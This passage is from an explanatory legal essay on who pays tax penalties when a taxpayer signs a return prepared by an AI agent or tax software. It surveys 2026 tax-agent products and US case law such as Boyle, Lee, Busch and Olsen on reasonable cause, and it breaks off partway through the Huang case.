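# Who bears liability when a person acts on an AI agent's faulty work

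## Tax penalties, AI agents and the three parties who might pay

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, such as reading a person's financial documents and filling in a tax return, with little human direction. When someone signs or acts on an agent's work and the work turns out to be wrong, the legal liability may fall on that person, on the professional or business that used the agent, or on the company that built it. The law on this question is unsettled. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a dispute over whether companies should pay for all harm their agents cause or only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented.

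A working group of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, convened by its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), found no agreed definition of an AI agent. In IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), the group instead identified features that bear on liability: an agent works without a human approving each step, chooses its own route to the goal, and acts on other systems through software tools. A chatbot mostly produces text that a person must then decide whether to use, whereas an agent may finish the job before the person first looks at its work.

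### What tax agents did in 2026

The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent body inside the US tax agency, warned people not to rely on tax chatbots alone. It cited an informal Washington Post review in which chatbots from two leading tax preparation companies gave wrong or irrelevant first answers to as many as half of 16 complex questions. Those chatbots gave advice and left the taxpayer to fill in the form, but by the 2026 filing season several companies were selling agents that filled it in.

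One such agent came from TaxGPT, a company founded in 2023 that sells AI tools to accountants. Bramwell (2026) reported in *TaxGPT Releases Autonomous Tax Workflow Agent* that the agent collects a client's wage statements, reports of investment income, partnership statements and spreadsheets from the accounting firm's folders or intake software. It then opens the firm's own tax program in a web browser, enters the figures, runs the program's error checks and flags anything that needs human judgement. According to Accounting Today's *TaxGPT AI agent aims to complete the whole tax return*, the agent moves through menus and fields as a person would, so the tax program needs no special connection to it, and nobody has to be present while it runs. A second TaxGPT agent compares the source documents with the finished return and lists the items most likely to interest an auditor. A certified public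 accountant (CPA) must settle those items and submit the return.

TaxGPT projects that a firm of 20 people handling 2,000 returns a season would save 45 minutes on each individual return, or 1,500 hours in all. This is the seller's forecast, but it shows what firms are buying. The accountant reviews instead of typing, and software has already picked out much of what the accountant reviews.

Magnetic, a competitor, includes a human check in its service. Its lead agent plans the return and assigns each tax schedule to a specialist agent, then one of Magnetic's tax professionals corrects the result, guided by confidence scores. The accounting firm then spends 20 to 30 minutes on its own high-level review. If an error changes the final tax by $10 or more, Magnetic waives the fee for that return. Accounting Today's *Magnetic launches tax agent with accuracy guarantee* (2026) reports that 3% of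 users claimed on this guarantee in spring 2026. The company says that 99.9% of fields on common forms are correct but rightly plays down the figure, since an agent can copy a mortgage interest payment perfectly and still enter it as a personal deduction when part of it belonged to a home office.

The largest reported trial involved Tax AI, which OpenAI built with Thrive Holdings for Crete, a network of more than 30 accounting firms. Tax AI processed 7,000 returns in the 2026 season. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) gives its accuracy as "up to 97%", but also reports that at launch only a quarter of returns had at least 75% of their fields right. Within six weeks, 86% of returns met that mark, though a return could meet it with up to a quarter of its fields wrong. Crete's accountants corrected the drafts and approved every final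 filing. Older software companies followed in the autumn. Wolters Kluwer added agents to its TaxWise program, according to *Wolters Kluwer Adds Agentic Tax Preparation to TaxWise* (Bramwell, 2026). *CCH Axcess Adds Agentic AI for Tax Preparation* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes a similar addition, which is meant to give professionals a stronger "starting point for review".

Taxpayers without an accountant could use agents too. In April 2026 the AI company Perplexity released a tax version of its general-purpose agent for subscribers paying $17 a month. It reads uploaded documents, asks follow-up questions and drafts a federal return on the official forms, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Launches AI Agent That Drafts Tax Returns* (2026). The same article reported that about a quarter of US workers planned to use AI to help file that year, up from 11% a year before. When PYMNTS tried the agent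 on a real return for *Can AI Do Your Taxes?*, the agent took roughly 20 visible steps and arrived at a balance $66 below that of the human-prepared version. The testers did not establish which figure was right. Perplexity's agent does not file the return, and the company describes the output as for reference only.

### Users, deployers and developers

The user is the person who acts on the agent's work, which in tax means the taxpayer who signs the return. The deployer is the professional or business that uses an agent to do work for others, such as an accounting firm or a tax software company. The developer is the company that builds the underlying AI model or the agent product. IMDA's working group used more categories, with separate ones for suppliers of tools, platforms and finished systems, but it treated its categories as archetypes and accepted that one organisation may hold several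 roles.

Which of these parties are involved depends on how the agent reaches the taxpayer. The simplest arrangement has only a user and a developer: a taxpayer gives a general-purpose agent a folder of documents and asks for a completed return. Perplexity's product is close to this, although the company supplies tax rules for the agent to consult.

A taxpayer may instead use an agent built into tax software. The software company is then the deployer, and also a developer if it built the agent on another company's model. Money named april and TurboTax among the tax software makers counting on AI features to make filing cheaper and easier.

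The line between general-purpose agents and tax software is already blurred. Anthropic's *Aiwyn Tax (formerly Column Tax)*, a listing in its directory of add-ons, describes how a taxpayer can give wage statements to Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose assistant, and get back a return calculated by Aiwyn's tax engine. Anthropic warns in the listing that it cannot verify that outside developers' tools will work as intended. Intuit TurboTax also advertises its help inside Claude and ChatGPT. A taxpayer who files this way has arguably used both kinds of product, and which label applies determines whether there is a deployer to hold responsible.

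Finally, an accountant may use an agent on a client's return. The client who signs the return is the user, though they may never see the agent. The accounting firm is the deployer, and TaxGPT or Magnetic is the developer, along with whichever company supplied the model. Even here the roles can merge. Thrive Holdings, for example, helped build Tax AI and describes itself as both an owner and an operator of businesses like Crete.

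### What a wrong return costs

If a return shows too little tax, the taxpayer owes the missing amount no matter who made the mistake. Interest on that amount runs from the return's due date until the day of payment, as BWFA's *Penalties and Interest for Paying and Filing Federal Income Taxes Late* explains. A penalty is added to the tax and interest, and is the part that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, or a court can excuse.

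The penalty that matters most for faulty work is the accuracy-related penalty, usually 20% of the underpaid tax. The IRS's *Accuracy-related penalty* gives two common grounds for it. One is negligence, which means not making a reasonable attempt to follow the tax laws. Signs of negligence may include leaving out income that a bank or client has reported to the IRS, or failing to check a deduction that seems too good to be true. The other ground is a substantial understatement, which for most individuals means that the return understates the tax by more than $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax, whichever is greater. This ground depends on the size of the error, so even a careful taxpayer can meet it. When both grounds apply, the IRS can charge the 20% only once, according to its penalty handbook, *Return Related Penalties* (2026).

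A separate penalty for filing late is 5% of the unpaid tax for each month or part of a month that the return is overdue, up to 25%. For returns more than 60 days late, IRS's *Failure to file penalty* lists a minimum of $525 if the return is due in 2026, or all of the unpaid tax if that is less. A taxpayer can face this penalty if an agent prepares a correct return but fails to file it.

Neither penalty applies if the taxpayer had reasonable cause, which roughly means that they took ordinary care. For the accuracy-related penalty, the taxpayer must also have acted in good faith. Officials and judges decide case by case. Under the IRS handbook, the most important factor is the effort the taxpayer made to report the right amount. Experience and education also count, and an isolated arithmetic or copying error may be excused. A reliance defence is the argument that a person should escape a penalty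 because they reasonably relied on someone or something else. Courts have a specific test for reliance on a professional adviser. The IRS's *Penalty Relief Due to Reasonable Cause* states that relying on a professional generally does not excuse a late return, so the defence mainly helps taxpayers whose returns were on time but wrong.

### A $3,000 penalty

For example, a taxpayer whose correct tax for the year is $60,000 gives an agent every document it needs. The agent makes a mistake, and the return she signs and files on time shows $45,000. The threshold is $6,000, because 10% of her correct tax is more than $5,000. Her $15,000 understatement is well above that, so the penalty is 20% of the $15,000 underpayment, or $3,000. If the return had shown $55,000, the $5,000 understatement would have been below the threshold, and the IRS could have charged the 20% penalty only on another ground,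 such as negligence.

She would have owed the $15,000 on a correct return too, so it is not a loss that the agent caused. The interest is roughly the price of having kept the government's money in the meantime. But nobody would have had to pay the $3,000 without the mistake.

The IRS sends her the bill in every arrangement, but who else she can blame depends on how the agent was used. If she gave a general-purpose agent a folder of documents, she can blame only the developer, which may have told her that the output was for reference only. If the agent came with her tax software, she can also blame the company that sold her the product for this job. If her accountant ran the agent, she paid a professional to get the return right and may not have known that an agent was involved. The first question in each case is whether the government should cancel the $3,000 because she relied on the agent.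 If it should not, the second is whether she should be able to recover the money from someone else.

### What tax law can and cannot show

Tax is a good place to study these decisions because courts have made the first of them so often. The Tax Adviser's *Avoiding an accuracy-related penalty through the reasonable-cause exception* (2018) reports that federal courts issued opinions on the penalty in more than 260 cases between June 2015 and May 2017, and calls it the most-litigated issue between taxpayers and the IRS over several years. Statute and regulations also set out the standard of care, and the regulations list the factors to weigh. Most areas in which people now use agents have neither this many decisions nor a written standard. The tax cases are a skewed sample, though, because they come from disputes that reached a judge, and taxpayers had no lawyer in about 60% of them. They are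 a better guide to the standard than to what happens to an ordinary taxpayer.

The same reasonable-cause rule applies whether people used human helpers or software. In the Simonsen case, a lawyer prepared the family's return with TurboTax and got a difficult point wrong. The Tax Court, which hears disputes with the IRS, cancelled the penalty because the law was unclear. In Galloway, the taxpayers claimed an education credit for a fifth year, when the law plainly allows four, and blamed confusion over a program's instructions. The court upheld the penalty.

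Human preparers also make the kind of mistake an agent might. *No Reasonable Cause Defense for Preparer’s Omission* (Journal of Accountancy, 2011) describes how an experienced CPA's firm left one income form, out of more than 160, off the return of Stephen Woodsum and Anne Lovett. The couple's correct tax was $4,240,927, and the return understated it by $521,473, or about 12%, which put them over the penalty threshold. The Tax Court upheld the penalty of about $104,000, even though the couple had given the firm the missing form.

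Tax is also unusual because the claimant is the state. According to the IRS handbook, penalties are meant to encourage people to comply. Compensation, one of the aims of liability that IMDA's working group listed, is barely a consideration, because the tax and the interest already repay the government. If a court excuses the taxpayer in the example, the $3,000 is no longer owed and no victim goes unpaid. In a hypothetical case that the working group examined, an agent departs from its instructions and causes losses to outsiders. Excusing that user leaves the outsiders with the loss unless somebody else pays. A ruling that forgives a taxpayer is therefore weaker support for forgiving a user whose agent has injured a private party.

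Tax also differs from tasks such as booking a flight or drafting a letter because the taxpayer must sign a declaration. TaxCure's *IRS Failure to File Penalty* lists a signature under penalties of perjury as one of four requirements for a valid return. The taxpayer therefore vouches personally for figures that an agent may have produced entirely.

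## The case that the person who signs should answer for the work

In the earlier example, the simplest view is that the taxpayer should pay the $3,000 because she signed the return. She chose to use an AI agent when she could have hired an accountant or filled in the form herself. She supplied the facts, since only she knew what she had earned and which documents to hand over. If the return shows $15,000 too little and the IRS never notices, she keeps the money. She also approves the return before it goes to the IRS, so she is the last person who can catch the mistake.

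Even if the taxpayer is responsible for the return she signed, an accountant or a software company may still owe her compensation for bad work. The claim is that she should answer to the government first and seek compensation afterwards, so the IRS doesn't have to work out which person or company made the error. The point about choice is weaker for a client whose accountant ran the agent without telling her, because she chose only the accountant.

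### A missed calendar entry

The leading authority for this view is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Boyle* (1985). Robert Boyle, a businessman, was the executor of his mother's will and hired a lawyer, Ronald Keyser, to handle the estate. Keyser told him the estate had to file a tax return but did not mention the deadline, June 14, 1979, nine months after her death. Boyle gave Keyser all the records. When he and his wife contacted Keyser several times that spring and summer, Keyser assured them the return would be on time. Boyle called on September 6 and learned it was already overdue. Keyser had apparently left the date off his master calendar.

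The estate filed three months late, and the IRS charged it a penalty of $17,124.45 plus $1,326.56 in interest. Boyle accepted the interest but sued to get the penalty back. Two lower courts sided with him, applying a test that excused a taxpayer who did not know tax law, gave the lawyer all the facts, stayed in touch and was otherwise careful. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed them.

The justices agreed that hiring a lawyer was prudent, but reasoned that Boyle's trust in Keyser, though it might settle matters between the two men, did not change what Boyle owed the government. Congress had given the executor the duty to file and defined it precisely, and anyone can find out a deadline and make sure it is met without "special training or effort". The court therefore drew what it called a bright line, holding that relying on someone else to file is not reasonable cause for filing late.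 Lawyers call such a duty non-delegable, meaning that a person keeps it even after asking someone else to perform it.

The court also reasoned that because the IRS has to monitor millions of Americans who calculate their own tax, it should not have to investigate why each late return was late. It added that a looser standard "would risk encouraging a lax attitude toward filing dates". Its only support for that prediction was a footnote citing two articles about tax collection abroad, one of them from *Time* magazine.

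Justice Brennan, joined by three other justices, wrote a separate opinion because he worried about how far the rule might reach. He noted that many executors are elderly widows and widowers, and that someone too ill or infirm to keep track of a deadline might deserve to be excused. The court left that question open because Boyle was capable of meeting the deadline.

In *Boyle*, the court also said that a client may reasonably rely on a lawyer's or accountant's advice about what the law requires. Most taxpayers are "not competent to discern error" in such advice, and requiring a second opinion would defeat the purpose of hiring an expert. A taxpayer whose lawyer wrongly says that no return is necessary may therefore have a good excuse for not filing. Courts had disagreed about clients whose advisers told them the wrong deadline, and the justices declined to settle the question.

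The decision thus divides the work on a return by what an ordinary person can check. A taxpayer can look up a deadline and ask for proof of filing, but few can tell whether a lawyer has read the tax code correctly. An AI agent may do both jobs in one session, deciding that an expense is deductible and then filing the return. *Boyle* firmly supports holding the user responsible if the return is late, but it helps a user whose deduction is wrong only if a court is willing to treat the agent like an accountant or a lawyer.

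### When nobody presses "send"

Boyle could have taken a paper return to the post office himself. Electronic filing puts more parties between the taxpayer and the IRS. A paid preparer who expects to file more than ten individual returns a year must generally file them electronically, usually through a software company. If the IRS rejects a return, it sends the notice back to the preparer by the same route and generally does not tell the taxpayer, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Extend the Reasonable Cause Defense for the Failure-to-File Penalty* (2024).

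Christopher and Priscilla Haynes's accountant sent their tax return through a software company on October 17, 2011, the last day allowed, and told Mr Haynes the same day that it was filed. The IRS rejected it because Ms Haynes's Social Security number was on the wrong line. No rejection notice reached the accountant or the couple, who found out ten months later. A lower court ruled against the couple because it decided that *Boyle* covered electronic filing.

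In *Christopher Haynes, et al v. USA* (2019), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, set that ruling aside without deciding whether *Boyle* applied. Everyone in *Boyle* accepted that the lawyer had been negligent, but a jury might find that the Hayneses' accountant had taken ordinary care. If he had, the couple would benefit, provided they had not been careless themselves. The court relied on a general rule that people who appoint someone to act for them are bound by that person's diligence as well as their failures. This rule seems hard to apply to software. A jury can consider whether an accountant should have phoned the IRS, but it is unclear what ordinary care would mean for a program.

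The closest parallel to an AI agent that fails to submit a return is a case from Tennessee. Kristin Intress and Patrick Steffen were going to be abroad around the filing deadline, so they asked their preparer to request an extension. On the last day, the preparer completed the form and queued it in her filing software but never pressed "send". She discovered this in October, and the couple received a penalty of $120,607.27. The Tax Adviser's *Reliance on preparer is not reasonable cause for late filing* (2019) reports that the court applied *Boyle* because taxpayers could still file on paper. The court suggested that the couple's argument would be much more plausible if the IRS required everyone to file electronically, or if filing on paper became too difficult for an ordinary person.

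The Eleventh Circuit was the first federal appeals court to decide the question. Wayne Lee, a surgeon, hired a CPA to prepare and file his returns for 2014 to 2016. Each year Lee reviewed the return and signed a form authorising the accountant to submit it. The accountant submitted none of them, apparently because his software could not handle returns that complex, and never told Lee. Lee found out when an IRS agent visited his office in December 2018.

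The penalties came to more than $70,000, and Lee lost more than that in credits. He had overpaid his 2014 tax by $288,409 and meant to put the money towards later years. By the time he filed, the IRS could credit only payments made since June 2015, and he had made his in April. The court's opinion, reprinted in Tax Notes' *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Boyle Rule Applies to E-Filed Returns* (2023), held that *Boyle* applied in full. Lee could have asked the accountant or the IRS whether the returns had arrived, or filed them on paper. The judges suggested that he could also have found out whether the firm's software was adequate before hiring the accountant. They accepted that the accountant might owe Lee damages, and Lee had already sued him and settled.

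Lee's case shows both the logic and the harshness of making the signer answer first. The government did not have to argue with him about his accountant's software, and he got some compensation from the person at fault. But he had done most of what a careful client would do. Judge Barbara Lagoa agreed with the result but wrote separately to warn taxpayers that, on filing deadlines, "the taxpayer is essentially alone". She was not sure that even an accountant's lie about having filed would excuse a missed deadline.

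The Taxpayer Advocate Service called the rule "grossly unfair" for people who file electronically and asked Congress to let them plead reasonable cause. Its proposal covers taxpayers who submit their returns through preparers, so it might not help someone who files through her own AI agent.

TaxGPT's and Perplexity's agents leave the submission to a person, so a missed deadline with them would probably still be a human mistake. If a user does tell an agent to file and it fails, *Boyle* very likely applies. In deciding Lee's case, the Eleventh Circuit cited a 2020 ruling, *All Stacked Up Masonry*, that relying on tax software does not excuse a late return. A message from the agent that it has submitted the return would not be enough either, because the IRS guidance the court quoted says an electronic return is not filed until the IRS acknowledges accepting it. A user can confirm acceptance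 with the IRS by phone or online without knowing any tax law, so the case for holding the signer responsible is stronger for deadlines than for anything else on a return.

### Blaming the software

When a return is on time but wrong, the question is whether the taxpayer took ordinary care over its contents. Taxpayers have blamed software for their errors since at least the 1990s, and the Tax Court has usually rejected the excuse. These rulings seem to support making the signer pay, but how strongly depends on what went wrong in each case.

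The U.S. Tax Court gave the standard reply to taxpayers who blame their software in *Michael G. Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000). Bunney left a $64,054 gain on the sale of his home out of his income, deducted $11,000 for buying a horse, and claimed $11,735 in legal fees when he could deduct only $1,476. He conceded these errors but argued that the tax form was complicated and that he had used a software program. The court answered that tax software is "only as good as the information one inputs into it" and upheld the penalty on those items.

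Later courts have repeatedly quoted that line, but it rests on very little evidence about software. The two sides had agreed the facts in advance, and the opinion contains nothing about which program Bunney used or what he typed into it. The judge attributed the errors to Bunney because Bunney had shown no other cause. The court did cancel the penalty on another item, for reasons unrelated to the software. Bunney had wrongly believed that half of his withdrawals from retirement accounts were taxable to his former wife, but no court had ruled on the point before and the IRS had taken inconsistent positions on it.

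In *Lam* (2010), the error was plainly in the input. Ms Lam used TurboTax and put trading losses on the same form as the expenses of her real estate business, although the losses belonged elsewhere and were subject to different rules. She also claimed losses on a rental property in which her father lived rent-free. At the trial she compared herself to Timothy Geithner, then the Treasury Secretary, who had also made tax mistakes while using TurboTax. According to the extracts in TaxProf Blog's *Tax Court Rejects "Geithner Defense"* (2010), the judge believed she had made her mistakes in good faith. She still had to pay, because she had not consulted a professional or looked at the IRS website, and a prudent person would have made more effort.

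*Reliance on tax software does not let taxpayer off the hook* (Smalley, 2017) describes the case of Barry Bulakites, an insurance consultant who accused TurboTax of luring him into some of his deductions. Bulakites claimed $31,000 of loan interest for one year and $48,000 for the next without paperwork to support either figure. He deducted about $50,000 a year in alimony, much of it based on a spoken agreement with his former wife that did not count for tax purposes. He also claimed a $185,673 loss from an earlier year, of which the IRS allowed $142. The errors were in what he entered. TurboTax fills in a return from the user's answers to a series of questions, and Smalley points out that users do not always understand the questions.

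The Tax Court still took this approach in an August 2026 ruling. Gerald and Jean Beacom claimed an $11,057 credit that TurboTax had carried forward from year to year. They thought it arose between 1999 and 2005, but a 2008 flood had destroyed their records. Current Federal Tax Developments' *The Perpetual Burden of Carryover Substantiation* reports that the court quoted *Bunney*, added that tax software is not a professional adviser, and upheld a $2,211.40 penalty. The couple lost because they could not prove they had ever been entitled to the credit, and nobody showed that the program had carried the number forward incorrectly.

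The cause of the error was less clear in *Morales v. Comm'r* (2012), a U.S. Tax Court case. Robert and Ronda Morales each claimed an $8,000 credit for first-time homebuyers, which was open only to people who had not owned a main home in the previous three years. They had sold their old home about six weeks too late to qualify. They blamed TurboTax, but each received a $1,600 penalty.

Neither of them gave the court the program's instructions or a record of what they had entered. The judge thought it "unlikely" that TurboTax would produce a result contrary to the tax code if people followed its instructions, and concluded that they had probably made a mistake themselves. That was a fair guess about a widely used program that applies fixed rules, but it would be much harder to justify for an AI agent whose drafts accountants still have to correct. In a footnote that later courts have noticed,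 the judge left open what would happen if a taxpayer proved a programming flaw or a faulty instruction.

### An extra two million dollars

The Busches came closer than the other taxpayers to blaming the program. They had paid $21,201.25 in mortgage interest and, by their account, typed that exact figure into their tax software. The program did not accept cents, so it dropped the decimal point and recorded a deduction of $2,120,125.

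Procedurally Taxing, a blog on tax procedure, quotes the court's opinion. The judge agreed that honest mistakes happen, that users may not fully understand a program's limitations, and that not every error should bring a penalty. But he thought the couple were focusing on the wrong mistake. "Their mistake was failing to review the return carefully enough", he wrote. The deduction was at least two columns wider than the other figures on the page, so even a quick glance would probably have caught it.

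*Busch* gives a firmer basis for the signer's responsibility than *Bunney* does. The *Bunney* line of cases holds taxpayers responsible for what they typed, so it gives little support for holding them responsible when they give an AI agent the right documents and the agent enters the wrong figures. The duty to review in *Busch* applies however the wrong figure got onto the return, including when a human preparer put it there. Procedurally Taxing argues that a taxpayer could not easily escape a penalty for an obvious addition error by blaming the accountant.

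Official advice about AI takes the same position. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?*, updated in January 2026, warns against relying solely on AI and reminds taxpayers that they are "ultimately responsible" for what their returns report. It recommends reviewing everything, verifying the calculations and consulting a professional if necessary. This is a consumer tip and binds neither the IRS nor the courts. It cites no ruling on AI, and a judge could not uphold a penalty simply because a taxpayer had ignored it. But it does make it a little harder for a taxpayer to claim that she had no warning.

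### When the program is at fault

Most of the software cases involve people who entered wrong information or lacked records to support their claims. Critics of the signer rule can reasonably object that such cases do not settle what should happen when the software itself is wrong. No taxpayer in these cases proved that a program had produced an incorrect return from correct facts. Marr's *You're Only as Good as Your Tax Software* identifies Kurt Olsen as the first taxpayer to succeed with the software excuse, but even he had made an input error.

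The Tax Court dealt with the objection most directly in 2025, in a case about Dealers Auto Auction of Southwest, a Phoenix company that had to file a form with the IRS whenever a customer paid more than $10,000 in cash. After receiving penalties for missing forms in 2014, the company bought a program called AuctionMaster to track the payments and prepare the forms. In 2016 it filed 116 forms, but the IRS found that at least 266 more were missing and charged penalties of $118,140.

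The company blamed the software. The IRS replied that a malfunction could never be an excuse and that, under *Boyle*, the duty to file could not be delegated. The court rejected both arguments. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Dealers Auto Auction of Southwest LLC v. Commissioner* explains that the company claimed the program had failed to alert it that forms were due, not that it had handed its duty over to the program. *Boyle* does not rule out an excuse for someone who was wrongly advised about the need to file. The court concluded that a malfunction could count as an event beyond the filer's control if the filer had used the software correctly.

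The company still lost. Its brief suggested only that there "may have been a failure with the computer system", according to the Journal of Accountancy's *LLC lacks reasonable cause for information-reporting failures*. The manual explained how to print the forms on request but did not promise that the program would file them, although the company claimed that it did. No evidence showed that employees had installed the program properly, learned how to use it or entered the right data. The company also missed an obvious warning sign when the number of forms dropped to 116, from the 212 in its records for 2014. It said the software had appeared to be working because it was producing at least some forms.

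*Dealers Auto Auction* weakens the strictest view of the signer's responsibility, that software can never be an excuse. How much it helps an ordinary taxpayer is less certain. The penalties in that case were for missing reports about other people's payments, and the regulations for those penalties specifically recognise events beyond the filer's control. The accuracy-related penalty has a separate test, based mainly on the taxpayer's effort to get the tax right. But the court drew on the *Morales* footnote, which does concern that penalty, so the two lines of cases may be converging. Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025) concludes from the decision that taxpayers will need evidence that their software worked properly and that they supervised it.

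Supporters of the signer rule have a better answer to the objection in the case of Woodsum and Lovett, who had to pay a penalty for an omission that was entirely their accountants' mistake. If taxpayers must pay when an experienced CPA's firm omits something, it would be odd to excuse them when an AI agent makes the same mistake.

That argument covers only mistakes that taxpayers can find by comparing the return with their own papers. Woodsum and Lovett could have looked for the missing income, and the Busches could have noticed the extra two million dollars. If an agent copies a mortgage interest payment correctly but puts it in the wrong category, it has made a legal mistake, but the figure on the return will still match the bank's statement. *Boyle* accepts that most people cannot detect an error of that kind in an accountant's advice. The Tax Court has so far refused to apply that reasoning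 to software users because it does not consider software a professional adviser, but that distinction does not make users any better at spotting the error.

A taxpayer who wants to test the question left open in *Morales* will need better evidence than earlier taxpayers had. In 2009 the Tax Court heard from a taxpayer who had left retirement withdrawals out of income and blamed information from a Google search. The court rejected the excuse because nothing substantiated it, according to CALT's *Woodard v. Comr., T.C. Sum. Op. 2009-150*. The user of an AI agent may have a stronger case if she keeps the documents and instructions she gave it and any record of the steps it took, which together could show that her facts were right and the agent's work was wrong. After Busch, she would also have to persuade the judge that a careful look at the return would not have revealed the mistake.

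## The case for excusing a person who relied reasonably

The main argument for excusing a taxpayer who relied on somebody else is that people hire experts to do work they cannot do themselves and usually cannot check. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in *Boyle* for advice about what the law requires, but not for deadlines. If the taxpayer in the earlier example had taken her papers to an accountant who misread the law, she would still owe the $15,000 of tax and the interest, but she would have a real chance of avoiding the $3,000 penalty.

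Someone who gives the same papers to an AI agent has a much weaker defence. Two American academics, Rodney Mock and Nancy Shurtz, criticised this gap for ordinary software in a newspaper article excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *Taxpayers Should be Able to Use Geithner/TurboTax Defense*. An accountant's client can often avoid a penalty by blaming the accountant, they wrote, while people who use a program on their own have little or no protection. They counted only two cases in which software users had won relief.

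According to figures The Tax Adviser published in 2018, taxpayers who claimed to have relied on a professional won more than 30% of their litigated cases, a noticeably higher rate than other taxpayers. The two groups may differ in other ways, since people who hire professionals may also keep better records. Still, relying on a professional seems to give taxpayers some protection from penalties.

The best-known complaint about unequal treatment involves Timothy Geithner. Before he became Treasury Secretary, he failed to pay $42,702 in social security and self-employment taxes on his income from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and he partly blamed TurboTax. The IRS waived his accuracy-related penalties. A taxpayer named Parker, who also worked for the IMF and used TurboTax, left out the self-employment tax too but had to pay a penalty. When he objected to special rules for the well-connected,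 the Tax Court replied that he had to prove his case on his own facts. Marr, who recounts both cases, also reports a law professor's finding that a prompt in the 2004 version of TurboTax would have revealed Geithner's mistake, so the comparison is better evidence of uneven treatment than of faulty software.

### Three things to prove

The Tax Court has a three-part test for taxpayers who claim to have relied on an adviser. It comes from *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner*, a 2000 decision that a federal appeals court upheld in 2002. The adviser must have been a competent professional with enough expertise to justify the reliance. The taxpayer must have given the adviser the necessary and accurate information, and must actually have relied in good faith on the adviser's judgement. The taxpayer has to prove all three parts, so missing evidence can defeat the claim.

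In *Ataya v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025), the U.S. Tax Court did not excuse two taxpayers who had relied on their return preparer. Hani Ataya and his mother, Inaam, owned a used-car business in California. In 2015 he took $1.5 million out of the company to pay for a family home. Neither of them reported the dividends they received from the company that year or the next. Steven Packey, who also prepared the company's returns, prepared theirs from documents that they and their bookkeeper supplied. The Atayas trusted him to get the returns right and did not read them before filing or look into his qualifications.

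By the time of the trial, the bookkeeper had died and most of the company's records were lost. The judge had no evidence that Packey was a competent tax professional and not enough evidence of what the Atayas had given him. Their own testimony was not enough to make up for this, so they had to pay. They might have lost even with better evidence, because the judge also found them negligent in their record-keeping. Mr Ataya, for instance, kept unused bank cheques in an office drawer.

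Other taxpayers escape penalties, sometimes in much less sympathetic circumstances. Federal Tax Procedure's *Tax Court Calls Out Yet Another Bullshit Tax Shelter* (2026) describes *Otay Project LP v. Commissioner*, decided that February. The court rejected the tax shelter but accepted the taxpayer's reasonable-cause defence, which removed all the accuracy-related penalties, including the 40% penalty for gross misstatements of value. Reasonable cause is a broader defence than reliance on an adviser, but the case shows that a taxpayer can be badly wrong about the tax and still avoid the penalty.

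### Four taxpayers in a regulation

The court's test builds on the Internal Revenue Service's *§ 1.6664–4* (2014), the regulation on reasonable cause for accuracy-related penalties. A taxpayer who relied on a professional has reasonable cause only if that reliance was reasonable.

In one example, a man gives a tax adviser full details of some state and local taxes, and the adviser wrongly tells him he can deduct them. The man has reasonable cause, provided nothing should have made him doubt the adviser. In another, a man asks a friend with no tax training how to pay less tax, and the friend recommends an investment that has "virtually eliminated" his own. The man gets no relief if he claims the same benefits without asking anyone else.

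The third taxpayer does odd jobs for a company, and his pay varies from week to week. The company's annual wage statement shows $29,729 but omits another $1,467. He copies the figure onto his return, and the regulation excuses him because he has no reason to know it is wrong. The last taxpayer hates doing his taxes, puts them off until April 15 and rushes through them that day. Some of his mistakes cost him money and others save him money, but he has no excuse for the tax he underpaid.

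People could use an AI agent in any of these ways. Someone who asks a chatbot how to pay less tax and claims whatever it suggests behaves much like the man with the friend. A person who uploads a folder on the evening of April 15 and signs whatever comes back resembles the man who rushed. The worker with the wrong wage statement is the most useful example for a careful user, because he relied on a document rather than professional advice, and the outcome depended on whether he had any reason to suspect the document was wrong.

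Another passage in the regulation fits an agent's copying errors even better. A large corporation that relies on wrong information compiled by its own divisions, such as the wrong date for when it began using some property, generally has reasonable cause if it had sensible internal controls designed to catch such errors. By analogy, a user who checked the agent's figures against her documents but missed an error should have a decent argument. The passage concerns companies with several divisions, so a court would have to be willing to extend it.

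### A patent attorney's typing error

In 2011 the U.S. Tax Court excused Kurt Olsen, a patent attorney at a national laboratory, for an error he made using tax software. In 2007 his wife had received interest from a trust that her mother's estate had set up, along with a tax form the couple had never seen. Olsen bought a more sophisticated version of his tax software to deal with it. He entered the trust's name and tax number correctly but made a mistake copying the rest of the form, so the interest did not appear on the return. He then reviewed the return with the program's checking features but missed the error.

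The couple underpaid their tax by $9,297, and the IRS charged a penalty of $1,859. The judge found Olsen honest, wrote that he "did not bury his head in the sand", and cancelled the penalty. Olsen had made a single copying error, had paid for better software because the form was unfamiliar, and had checked his work.

*Olsen* has no force as precedent because the court decided it under a simplified procedure for small cases, which also allows no appeal. Marr argues that the decision was also wrong, because a "TurboTax defence" ought to concern mistakes made by the software, and this one was Olsen's own. He had consulted neither a professional nor the IRS website, a failure that had counted against Ms Lam a year earlier, and he could have noticed that the interest was missing from the finished return. Marr would have upheld the penalty, or at most excused Olsen for his good faith without considering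 the software.

Marr is right that the case does little for people who want to blame a program. But the judge never found that the program was at fault. He treated the upgrade and the checks as signs of Olsen's effort, which is close to the narrower reasoning Marr would have preferred. *Olsen* gives modest support to the idea that choosing a suitable AI agent and checking its work count as ordinary care. The contrast with Woodsum and Lovett, who had to pay for their accountants' omission, suggests that a taxpayer's own effort can matter more than the quality of the help.

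### "You don't report anything"

*Huang v. United States of America* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, offers a stronger case for blaming the software. Jiaxing Huang, who had no lawyer, asked for a refund of penalties on gifts from her parents. They lived abroad and had given her money in 2015 and 2016 to help her settle in the United States and buy a house. She used TurboTax, whose guidance for people who had received gifts was that "no matter how much or how little, you don't report anything", because reporting was the giver's job.

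That is wrong for large gifts from abroad. The recipient must report them on Form 3520, and the penalty for a late form can reach 25% of the gift even if no tax is due. Huang learned about the form in April 2018 and promptly filed it for 2015 and 2016. The IRS automatically charged her penalties of $62,496.25 for the first year and $28,742.50 for the second, a total of $91,238.75.

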